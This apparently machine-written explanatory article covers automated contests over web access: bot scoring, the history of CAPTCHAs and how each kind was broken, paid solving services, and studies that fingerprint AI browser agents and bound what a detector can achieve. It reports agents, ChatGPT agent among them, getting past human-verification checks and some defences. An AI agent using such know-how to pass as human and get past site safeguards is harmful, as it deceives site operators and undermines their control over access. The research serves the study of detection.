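# Defensive and acquisitive AI agents: how automated contests over web access evolve

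## What are defensive and acquisitive agents, and what do they contest?

Most websites send their pages to anyone who requests them, and programs can request pages as easily as people can. Site owners therefore use automated systems to decide which visitors to serve, while companies that want what the sites hold build automated systems to get it. With each page request, the two sides contest access to prices, news articles, concert tickets and server capacity.

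A request for a product page at an online shop may come from a shopper's browser, a search engine, an AI company collecting text, a rival checking prices, or an AI assistant buying shoes for its user. The shop's server receives only partial clues about who sent it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts these clues by origin. Every client has to reveal an internet address, and it usually sets up an encrypted session. It can also send optional information, such as a login or a line of text naming its software. The server adds what it can observe, such as the time of the request. None of this proves who is asking, because the sender controls the software that produces most of it. After the server sends the page, the shop cannot tell whether a person is reading it or a program is storing it.

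Many shops leave the sorting to a specialist such as Cloudflare, which runs a network between websites and their visitors and sells bot blocking to the sites' owners. According to its technical documentation, *Bot scores*, fixed rules compare each request with a database of known malicious software, and a confident match gets a score of 1. A machine-learning model gives most other requests a score from 2 to 99, where a higher number means a likelier human and anything from 2 to 29 counts as "likely automated". The shop's owner writes a rule in advance, perhaps to admit every request that scores 30 or more and challenge the rest, and software applies it without anyone looking at the request.

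The owner wants customers and does not want to pay for serving visitors who bring in nothing. Whoever sent the request wants the price, the text or the shoes as cheaply as possible. The two sides contest the terms of access: who gets in, how fast, what they can reach, and who pays for it.

### Two labels

An acquisitive agent is an automated system whose task is to obtain data, goods or access from systems that others run. A defensive agent is an automated system that decides for a site whom to admit, slow, mislead or refuse. Both terms describe what a system does, not how intelligent it is. A short script that copies prices every night and an AI system that can plan a holiday are both acquisitive agents.

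Most defensive agents in use are rules and classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples to sort new ones. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, the company's classifier makes the majority of its detections. Language models were added recently, mostly in supporting roles. In March 2025, Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced AI-written decoy pages, which a site serves to suspected scrapers to waste their effort or expose them. Akamai, a competing network company, added an assistant that turns plain-English instructions into security rules, which Walter (2026) described in *Closing the Gap Between Detection and Protection with AI-Assisted Custom Rules* in August 2026. In both products, the language model writes text or drafts a rule, and a simpler system evaluates the visitor. Speed is probably one reason. DataDome's *Bot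 Protection Solution Brief*, a sales document, advertises a delay of under two milliseconds per request, which leaves little time to run a large language model.

### Who takes what, and for whom

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk. Search crawlers copy pages into an index so that a search engine can point people to those pages. Site owners have mostly welcomed search crawlers because they bring readers. Google alone supplies about 88% of referral traffic, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a mid-2026 Cloudflare review by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear.

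Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect text for building language models, which doesn't send readers back to the source sites. Weiss and colleagues report that by June 2026 these crawlers made 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare sorts by purpose, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix several purposes made about another 36%. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site owner can hardly refuse the AI use without losing visitors from search. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, so it gains from site owners' discontent with this arrangement.

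Scraping means extracting data from web pages by program, with or without permission. Commercial scrapers take prices, listings or articles for companies that use or resell them, and many avoid identifying themselves. *AI Pulse* (Emmons, 2025) reports that these evasive scrapers generated nearly three times as much traffic on Akamai's network as AI bots did; Akamai sells protection against both. Commercial scrapers overlap with training crawlers. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) notes that some AI companies get publishers' content through third-party scrapers, so a site that blocks an AI company's own crawler may still supply that company.

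Delegated agents are a recent development. A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser to carry out a task, and a delegated agent is a browser agent acting for one identified user who could have done the task in person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how a browser agent works. The software passes the page's structure or a screenshot to a language model, the model picks an action such as clicking or typing, and the software carries out the action and repeats the cycle with the changed page. The researchers gave seven browser agents three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum), and all seven completed them, typically within three minutes. A delegated agent obtains a ticket, a purchase or an answer for its one user.

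A chatbot that fetches a page to answer a user's question falls between these kinds. It serves one person, as a delegated agent does, but it only reads. Wang and colleagues class these fetchers separately, as assistant crawlers. One company can run several kinds of system at once. Emmons found that OpenAI was running training crawlers, search crawlers, fetchers and agents.

### Why "automated" stopped meaning "unwanted"

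Lee and Elmore, of Cloudflare's bot-detection team, recall in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that people who defended websites used to treat human visitors as fine and programs as trouble. The rule was crude, but it worked because automation was a usable sign of purpose. Apart from search engines and a few other useful crawlers, whoever automated their visits usually wanted to do something no human visitor could, such as copy an entire catalogue overnight.

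A delegated agent breaks that link. It can open the same pages as its user, at a similar pace, and buy the same shoes. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorised agent, because the agent exercises the user's entitlement, not one of its own. They write from the consumer's side, and Boulos works at an AI company, Imbue. But Cloudflare, which earns money from blocking bots, comes close to the same view. It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them directly.

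Site owners can reasonably object that many pages are free because people see the advertisements beside them, and an agent that fetches the text without displaying the page removes the reason for publishing it. The owner also cannot tell whether the text will go into one private summary or into a model used by millions. Pattison and colleagues themselves acknowledge that agents can operate at superhuman scale and that bad actors impersonate ordinary users. The disagreement is therefore about what the user was entitled to. Sending an agent changes little if the user was entitled to the information outright, but it changes the terms of the exchange if access was conditional on looking at the page.

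Sorting visitors into people and programs does not resolve this, and it is becoming harder. Lee and Elmore report sessions that pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. Akamai's data show that even ordinary AI crawlers now send information to sites as well as reading them. Online shops receive 44.8% of the requests that send information, though Zorz (2026), in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking*, points out that Akamai did not disclose what actions these requests perform.

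### The site's instruments

**robots.txt** is a file in which a site's owner asks certain crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary. According to Pattison and colleagues, most scrapers complied before 2024. Some AI crawlers now ignore the file or follow it selectively, and owners often write it incorrectly.

**A CAPTCHA** is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Sites usually show one when a visitor might be a program. Programs have learned to solve one kind after another.

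**Fingerprinting** identifies a visitor's software from technical traces, such as screen resolution, time zone and installed plugins, and from behavioural ones, such as typing rhythm, scrolling and mouse movement. It reduces visitors' privacy, because a site can use the same traces to track them for advertising.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests a visitor may make in a given time, regardless of what the requests are for. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests per second. An office or a privacy service may put many people behind a single internet address, so the site might allow a shared address a hundred, based on a guess about how many people use it.

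Newer instruments require visitors to supply proof of work or a signed identity. For proof of work, the visitor's machine must complete a computation before the site serves it. This takes almost no computing power for one reader but a good deal more for a bulk scraper. A signed identity is a cryptographic signature that proves who operates an agent. OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms.

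**A false positive** is a legitimate visitor wrongly treated as unwanted. People who use screen readers, or whose employer routes all staff traffic through one gateway, are at higher risk because their traffic looks unusual. DataDome advertises a false positive rate below 0.01%, which would mean fewer than 100 mistakes in a million human visits. However, the company sells the product, and its brochure doesn't explain how it measured the rate.

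In an independent study of a related question, *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated research browsers to 10,000 popular sites and were blocked by 7% to 15% of them, depending on the browser's configuration. Every visitor in the study was a program, so Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, is wrong to present the result as detection systems misfiring on real traffic. The block rate depended heavily on the site's supplier. Sites behind Cloudflare blocked the research browsers 37% of the time and sites behind Akamai 26%, while the rate for suppliers that do not switch on bot detection by default ranged from 0 to 16%. Many refusals may therefore reflect a supplier's default setting more than any decision by the site's owner.

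### How much of the traffic is automated

On Cloudflare's network, programs now request more web pages than people do. Osmonbekov reported in July 2026 that the company put the programs' share at 57.5%, and Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put it above half at the end of September. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that the measure counts requests for web pages and leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, email and total bandwidth. The share depends heavily on the measure used. Cloudflare's undated page *The bot-dominated Internet* gives bots nearly a third of "all Internet activity".

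According to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), programs generated over 53% of web traffic in 2025, compared with 51% in 2024. Imperva, owned by the French group Thales, also sells bot protection, so the two best-known figures come from firms that profit when the number is high.

AI systems account for much less. 51Degrees, a data and technology company, analysed more than three billion website visits over the twelve months to May 2026 and attributed 13% of sessions to AI companies' bots, up from 8% a year earlier. Its chief executive regards these bots as potentially the most harmful to publishers, so the firm is not neutral either, though its interest differs from that of a company that sells bot-blocking tools. According to Benjamin, the figure omits Google's search crawler, which also gathers material for AI, and hired scrapers that pass for people or other bots. Cloudflare's average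 for AI bots in 2025 was 4.2% of page requests. The two figures do not contradict each other, because a session can contain many requests and the periods differ.

Delegated agents make up a small part of that AI share. HUMAN Security, another seller of bot detection, found that agents performing browser tasks accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. The company's headline figure was growth of 7,851% in a year, but from almost nothing. Growth has continued, and DataDome measured a 41.5% increase in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026).

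All these counts come from defensive agents, which miss programs that pass for people and sometimes mistake people for programs. No provider sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure automated traffic. It is reasonably safe to say that automated requests are now about half of web traffic and that AI accounts for a minority of them, but the decimal places in the published figures are not reliable.

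### Three open questions

Does the contest settle, whom does it favour, and who oversees it?

The contest would settle only if it reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its effort or method alone. Lee and Elmore expect detection to make imitating human behaviour so expensive that the defenders win. Pattison and colleagues observe that someone soon finds a way around each new defence, and that the struggle destroys value on both sides.

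A company that supplies both sites and scrapers can do well however the contest between them goes. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies use Cloudflare, by its own count, and so do the owners of more than a fifth of the web.

Oversight is becoming harder because the defences now change without anyone editing them. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026) describes an engine that writes and discards its own blocking rules during an attack, although Cloudflare's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* lists rule-writing as still to come. Continuous retraining is already in place, and Cloudflare advises customers to review their rules periodically because scores can shift as the model learns. A shop owner who starts challenging every request that scores below 30 in August may be challenging different people by December, even if the rule has not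 changed.

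## Why did each kind of CAPTCHA stop working?

In 1997, spammers were using programs to submit web addresses to AltaVista, an early search engine, so that their pages would rank higher. Andrei Broder and his team there began showing each submitter a picture of distorted text to retype, which people could read easily but the text-recognition software then on sale could not. According to course notes from Rutgers University, this was the first known use of such a test to block automation.

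The filter worked well in practice, but *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, points out that its designers only meant to stop off-the-shelf software. It offered little protection against someone who wrote a program to beat it. By 2002, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written one for a similar test at Yahoo, which showed one distorted word from a list of 850. Their program passed about 80% of the time, ending the five-year-old assumption that only people could read slightly warped words.

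### Why a broken test might still be a gain

Yahoo's test came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford had coined the word CAPTCHA in 2000. In their 2003 paper, they welcomed Mori and Malik's success.

CAPTCHA's designers wanted to build them the way cryptographers build ciphers, on an explicit assumption that others could try to disprove. Some ciphers of the time were secure as long as nobody could factor a 1,024-bit number in a reasonable time. Similarly, a CAPTCHA would be secure as long as nobody could write a program to solve a problem that AI researchers agreed was hard, such as reading distorted words.

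Under their definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β. It must also be possible to convert any program that passes with a probability above η into one that solves the hard problem better than any program then in existence. So either the test separates people from programs, or somebody has written a program that passes that often and has also solved a problem that AI researchers wanted solved. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a "win-win situation".

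The argument only works if breaking the test takes real progress in AI. Designers were therefore required to publish the test's code and could not rely on a secret database. If a site took its questions from a secret book, an attacker could pass by getting hold of the book, and nobody would learn anything about AI.

They also saw that a reading test can't be strengthened the way a cipher can, by moving from 1,024-bit to 2,048-bit numbers when the shorter ones become too easy to factor. They proposed repeating the test instead, since a program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. If people pass more often than programs, a site can use enough rounds to tell them apart almost with certainty. However, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between their pass rates, so halving the gap means about four times as many puzzles.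 Once programs pass as often as people, repetition no longer helps.

Von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected to solve every problem used in a CAPTCHA eventually. A site would then have to switch to a new problem. They thought this acceptable because a CAPTCHA, unlike an encrypted letter, only has to work at the moment a visitor answers it.

### Distorted text

Designers spent the next decade making the text harder to read. BaffleText, from 2003, replaced dictionary words with nonsense strings on a cluttered background, and other schemes made it difficult for programs to separate letters. According to *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011), the commonly accepted goal was for programs to succeed at most 0.01% of the time and people at least 90%.

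In *Text-based captcha strengths and weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) examined 15 schemes from popular websites and found 13 vulnerable to automated attack. Their program passed the test on Visa's payment gateway 66% of the time and eBay's 43% of the time, according to The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* (2011). Only Google's own test and reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009, consistently resisted the program.

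The better sites held out largely because they could change their puzzles quickly. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes one researcher's program that solved 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. News of the program appeared in mid-December 2009, and by 24 January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again. The researcher had not updated the program by the time of the study. In most computer security contests, such as spam filtering, the attacker keeps producing new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, and Motoyama and colleagues judged that the conscientious defender had "largely won the war" against software.

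Defenders kept their advantage only while each new style of puzzle required a new program to solve it. For text puzzles, that advantage ended in 2013, when Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues from Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams published *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They had trained a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs, and the same approach transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. The web page for the 2011 paper by Bursztein and colleagues now carries a warning that general methods have made the paper's design advice obsolete. Distorted text had lasted about sixteen years, although many individual schemes failed much sooner.

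This example best supports the 2003 argument. Google's system also read more than 90% of the street numbers in a difficult collection of tens of millions, which was real progress on a hard problem. It is less clear that CAPTCHAs drove this progress, because Google also had reason to read house numbers for its maps. But CAPTCHAs did supply labelled images of the kind that programs learn from. From 2007, reCAPTCHA used people's answers to transcribe scanned text that software could not read, and Google later did the same with house numbers.

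### Paying people to solve the puzzles

A CAPTCHA that no program can solve may still let programs in, because their operators can send the puzzle to paid workers, who type the answer. The 2003 definition does not cover this, because it only limits what a program can do by itself. The site loses its protection without any benefit to AI research.

Motoyama and colleagues studied the market for paid human CAPTCHA solving, mostly between September 2009 and February 2010. They bought answers from eight services, submitting a puzzle to each every five minutes, and signed up as workers with two. All but one of the services got 86–89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day.

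Wages for people who solved CAPTCHAs fell quickly. Employers advertised up to $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007, about $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers earned as little as $0.50. Anyone with an internet connection could do the job, so recruitment moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000, though prices ranged from $1 to $20.

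At these wages, people were cheaper than software. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and got 30% of its answers right would have to be used more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people at $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles. A well-run site would change its puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

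Once attackers can buy answers, a CAPTCHA becomes a small fee rather than a test of what a visitor can do, and an attacker will pay it whenever access is worth more. At $1 per 1,000 answers, the fee is a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues used the example of email spam, which an earlier study estimated brought in roughly $0.00001 per message. At that rate, a spammer who buys one answer to open an email account recovers the fee after about 100 messages, and loses money only if the email provider closes the account sooner.

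The fee may be enough to deter spammers from an obscure blog, but it can hardly matter to someone who resells concert tickets. Motoyama and colleagues still thought CAPTCHAs were useful as a cheap first check before more expensive ones, such as the text-message codes Google had begun to require for suspicious sign-ups. The fee does not seem to have risen since. cside's *Why CAPTCHAs Are No Longer Reliable Bot Defense* (2026) puts it at $0.50 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, though cside sells an alternative and benefits from making CAPTCHAs look cheap to defeat.

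### Image grids

In 2012, Google began replacing distorted text with grids of photographs from Street View, according to *Dazed & Confused* by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023). Ng Chong, who runs information technology at the United Nations University, told Live Science that Google was betting that recognising objects in messy, real-world photos "was still a uniquely human skill" (*Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*).

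The grids worked for about four years. By 2016, researchers using deep learning could solve around 70% of them. That is thousands of times the 0.01% success rate that designers had once aimed to hold programs to, and a program that fails can usually try again.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) raised the figure to 100%. Their program always got through eventually, although its first guess about an image was right 82.4% of the time. It often needed several puzzles to pass, but they found no significant difference between the number it had to solve and the number people did. They ran their trials on Google's demonstration page, and a working site may be stricter.

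Google's service did stop the program in one set of trials, for reasons that had little to do with the pictures. After the twentieth run it presented more and more puzzles, and the researchers gave up after about 200. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that whether the service treated a visitor as human depended heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history. Plesner told Live Science that many of the safeguards checked how a visitor solved the puzzle rather than whether they could solve it.

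The image grids fit the 2003 argument less well than text does. Plesner and colleagues broke them in 2024 by adapting object-recognition software that anyone could download. Other researchers had already developed that software for other purposes, so breaking the test added little to AI. The defender's old advantage has also shrunk. According to *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), vendors could once easily defeat a specialised program by switching to a new type of puzzle, but general-purpose models threaten that defence because they are not tied to one type.

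### The checkbox and the invisible score

From December 2014, most visitors to sites with the new version of Google's CAPTCHA saw only a box labelled "I'm not a robot". When they clicked it, Google's software assessed their cookies, their internet address, and the movement and timing of their clicks. Visitors who looked suspicious then got the picture grid. Any program can tick a box, so instead of relying on a human skill, Google assumed that people have a browsing history and a way of using a page that programs lack.

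Searles, Prapty and Tsudik report that by 2016 researchers had beaten both the checkbox and the grid behind it with high accuracy. In July 2025, users saw ChatGPT agent, a consumer browser agent from OpenAI, click through Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" check without having to solve a puzzle. One observed pass does not give a success rate, and Cloudflare's check is a different product from Google's. But the earlier results came from specialists who set out to break a test, while the person using ChatGPT agent needed no special skill.

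In 2018, Google removed the checkbox as well. The third version of reCAPTCHA runs in the background, tracks a visitor's behaviour through the session and gives the site a score between 0 and 1. The site's owner decides what to do when the score is low. This version relies on the same assumed advantage as the checkbox but uses more of the visitor's behaviour.

Invisible scoring is still in use after eight years, but its lifespan is hard to compare with the others because it sets no task to solve. It can fail only by misjudging people and programs, and how often it misjudges today's AI agents is disputed. Some people have too little browsing history to earn a good score. Plesner and colleagues note that sites often send these visitors back to the older version with its picture grid. A person with a bad score can then get through by solving a puzzle that programs can also solve.

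### What the tests cost people

Distortions and image grids made the tests harder for people too. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 paid online workers solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared the results with the fastest published attacks on each type.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
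|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider puzzle | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The programs appear to outperform people almost everywhere in the table, but the comparison is rough. The programs' figures come from separate papers that tested different versions of the puzzles. For distorted text, the researchers had no answer key, so "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with one another. Ignoring capitalization raises overall agreement from 65% to 85%. The checkbox figure matches the share of participants whom Google let through on a click alone, so it probably reflects Google's trust in them more than their ability. On Google's image grid, the program was only slightly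 more accurate than people and no faster than many of them.

Even so, the original idea doesn't work with these solve rates. Repeating a test only helps while people pass more often than programs do. If people solve 81% of the grids and a program solves 85%, each extra round removes a larger share of people than of programs.

Solving time in the study also depended on context. Half of the 1,000 participants in the main experiment knew their task was to solve CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought they were testing account-creation forms. The second group took 26.7% longer on average. In a follow-up on abandonment, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, even though they were being paid. The solving times therefore come from people who were willing to persist, and frustrated customers may do worse.

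For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA to the real account-creation and password-recovery pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine. Instead of using paid volunteers, they recorded more than 3,600 people who used these pages over 13 months, without telling them beforehand. In a survey afterwards, 40% called the image version annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox.

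From there they estimated that people worldwide had spent at least 819 million hours on 512 billion reCAPTCHA sessions, worth $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. That is just under six seconds a session and about $7.45 an hour. In their introduction, they extrapolated the number of sessions from a report of 100 million daily users in 2010, assuming that the number of users stayed the same, though they think it probably grew. Students who use the web all day are also likely to be faster than most people. The total could be much too high or much too low, but hundreds of millions of hours is plausible.

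Searles, Prapty and Tsudik concluded that reCAPTCHA has "an immense cost and no security" and that sites should stop using it. The claim about cost is well supported, but "no security" goes too far if security includes making attacks more expensive, which is how Motoyama and colleagues defended CAPTCHAs in 2010.

### Do puzzles still slow attacks down?

CAPTCHA vendors now make much the same defence. hCaptcha (2026) argued in a February post on its own site that puzzles remain "highly effective" because they slow attackers down and raise their costs. The company says it uses many kinds of puzzle at once and quickly replaces any that programs start to solve. It reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% after a site installs its Enterprise product, even at sites that already had other defences.

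If the figures are accurate, some customers saw far fewer detected attacks after they installed the product, but the figures cannot show that the puzzles were the reason. The Enterprise product also includes invisible detection, and the post does not separate the effects. Sites tend to buy protection when attacks are at their worst, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The company does not say how many sites it measured or for how long, and there is no comparison group. Most importantly, the count leaves out attacks that pass for ordinary visitors, so a 90% fall could mean that most attackers gave up, moved to another site or stopped being noticed.

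Vendors disagree about CAPTCHA puzzles, and each firm's view fits what it currently sells. Arkose Labs, which made its name with game-like CAPTCHAs, now calls the assumption that humans are legitimate and bots are not "fundamentally broken", and says it has not been a CAPTCHA company for a long time.

Johannes Ullrich, who does not sell CAPTCHAs, is dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a security college. In *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, Ullrich (2026) describes adding Cloudflare's Turnstile, which usually works without a puzzle, to some pages of his own site. Only one of about 300 requests passed, and he received few complaints from real visitors. The sample is small, and he assumes the failed requests came from bots, but the result suggests that much automated traffic is too simple or too cheaply run to pass even a light check. Ullrich considers a test successful if getting past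 it costs more than the data is worth.

Newer systems differ from older ones more in what they check than in their purpose. AltaVista's test checked only whether a visitor could read a word. Turnstile, reCAPTCHA's third version and their competitors consider the visitor's device, IP address, cookies and past behaviour. Even where a puzzle remains, how the visitor solves it may matter more than the answer. *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, published by Roundtable, a company that sells detection, accepts that AI models can find the traffic lights in an image puzzle but argues that they do so differently from people.

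These systems would not count as CAPTCHAs under the 2003 rules because they depend on data and code that their operators keep secret. Von Ahn and colleagues offered the consolation that breaking a CAPTCHA would solve a problem in AI, but getting past one of these systems does not solve any stated problem. Distorted words shut out visitors who could not see them, and a background check can also shut out someone who can solve every puzzle but whose browser has no history.

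## Can a website still tell an AI agent from a person?

Most sites that use a CAPTCHA service now judge visitors without showing them a puzzle. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found code from at least one of four leading services on 35,786 of them. On 67% of those, the code belonged to reCAPTCHA's third version, which gives each visitor an invisible score. The number of protected sites is higher, because owners usually put these checks on sign-up and payment pages, which the researchers did not visit. Some owners may also load the code and ignore the score. From tests on their own pages, the researchers concluded that signals about a visitor's browser and account, rather than puzzles, now decide whether an automated visitor gets in.

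These checks work only if agents and people produce different signals. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference by building websites, sending AI agents to them and recording what the server could observe.

### What the network and the browser reveal

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built ten versions of a simple site, nine of them with defences. They tested six AI agents. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran on cloud servers, OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' laptops, and Browser Use ran both ways. For comparison, the researchers ran six older automation programs and made 40 visits to the sites themselves.

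They grouped the signals into three layers, in the order a server receives them. The first is the internet address, which shows the visitor's network. The second is the opening message of the encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. This list varies between programs. The third is the set of browser and device properties that a script can read once the page has loaded.

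The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit or label the visit human. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the address and 45.4% using only the opening message. Neither layer could reliably separate agents running on the same laptop, because they shared a network connection and often the same browser software. Cloud agents were easier to identify, and the opening message alone identified ChatGPT Agent every time. Accuracy rose to 93.1% with browser and device properties, and to 99.3% with all three layers together. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a similar method that also uses the timing of network traffic.

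The result for people rests on only 40 visits, all made by the researchers on two Linux laptops. Each round of testing held out a fifth of the data, which included only about eight human visits. People and local agents used the same laptops, so the classifier could not tell them apart by machine. But eight visits are too few to show whether a site would wrongly flag one person in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other browsers, operating systems or hardware, and several of the agents changed noticeably during the four-month study.

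They also point out that a site can identify an agent and still fail to block it. Every agent left recognisable traces, yet two of the six got past all nine sets of defences in at least one configuration. Combining several defences stopped most of the automated tools. Some of the blocks had little to do with the strength of the defence. In 20 attempts, Claude for Chrome declined to solve one of the CAPTCHAs, citing its safety guidelines, and the researchers counted those visits as blocked. Modes that vendors advertise as harder to detect were often easier to detect, because they produced combinations of properties that ordinary browsers rarely have.

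### What behaviour adds

Wang and colleagues also recorded how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They gave seven agents three everyday tasks. Four of the agents were the same as in the other study: ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern. The other three were OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students supplied 546 human sessions on their own computers.

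The researchers report an F1 score for each agent. It combines the share of the agent's visits that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's labels for that agent that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Signals | Fayolle and colleagues: accuracy | Wang and colleagues: F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | not tested |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% | not tested |
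| Address and opening message | 80.6% | not tested |
| Browser and device | 93.1% | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | not tested | 0.9994 |
| All signals in the study | 99.3% | 1.00 |

Browser and device properties look weaker in the second study, where they scored low, but most of the errors were confusions among three agents that ran on the same computers and had identical browser properties, rather than agents mistaken for people. No student's browser matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the students used their own machines. If an agent runs on its user's laptop, the two may well have the same browser and device properties.

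Behaviour separated the visitors almost perfectly. People typed at a much less regular pace than any agent, and the agents differed from one another in how they entered text and scrolled. But when the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score based on behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The score based on both behaviour and browser properties stayed at 0.93 or above.

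Behaviour also takes time to observe. The behaviour-only classifier reached its best performance after about three minutes, and by then an agent had typically finished its task. With browser properties added, one minute was enough.

The classifier can identify only the seven agents in its training data, and the human sessions all came from undergraduates at one university. Wang and colleagues also found that the agents in their standard form did not actively try to avoid detection. They think the differences may shrink as agents get better at imitating people.

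Cloudflare's free bot controls did much worse on the same website and fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus in its public directory of bots, so the block probably relied on the agent identifying itself. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid product.

Some detectors miss agents because they have no category for them. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues trained four detectors to sort visitors into people and ordinary bots, then gave them sessions by an AI agent (*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, 2026). Three of the four labelled 30% to 39% of these sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the new detectors caught every agent session in the test.

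That perfect score probably overstates how well the method would work on a real website. All 1,025 agent sessions came from one company's model operating a browser through one kind of automation software. The human sessions came from a separate public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, so the detectors may partly have learned differences between the datasets rather than between agents and people. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the signal to the automation software rather than the agent's reasoning, so an agent built differently might not produce it.

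### The limit on any detector

If agents come to resemble people more closely, even the best possible detector will start to fail. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) quantifies this decline for AI-written text, but the result holds for any two sources of data, including visits by agents and visits by people.

Suppose a site records certain signals for every visit. Some combinations of signals are more likely to come from people and others from agents. The total variation distance, d, measures how far apart the two patterns are. Take any set S of combinations, and compare the probability that an agent's visit falls in S with the probability that a person's visit does. The distance is the largest difference that any choice of S can produce:

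d = max over S of | P(agent's visit in S) − P(person's visit in S) |

If agents and people produce the same signals equally often, d is 0. If they never produce the same combination, d is 1.

A detector amounts to a choice of S, because it flags the visits whose signals fall in that set and admits the rest. The first probability is then its true positive rate, the share of agents that it flags. The second is its false positive rate, the share of people that it flags. No set gives a difference larger than d, so:

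true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ d

If d is 0.2 and a site is willing to wrongly flag 1% of people, it can catch at most 21% of agents. To catch 90% of agents while still flagging only 1% of people, it needs signals for which d is at least 0.89.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the same limit as an error rate. When both sources are equally common, the best possible detector is wrong in (1 − d)/2 of cases, where d is the distance between them. At a distance of 0.2, that is 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. More training data can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it.

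Conversely, if a detector catches nearly all agents and flags almost no people, the formula implies that d is close to 1 for the visits in the test. The laboratory results therefore suggest that the limit hardly restricts detection of the agents of early 2026, at least when those agents are not trying to hide. It may restrict detection more later. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that larger models in the GPT-2 family, an early series from OpenAI, wrote text closer to human text than smaller ones did. It is not yet known whether successive browser agents are getting closer to human behaviour in the same way.

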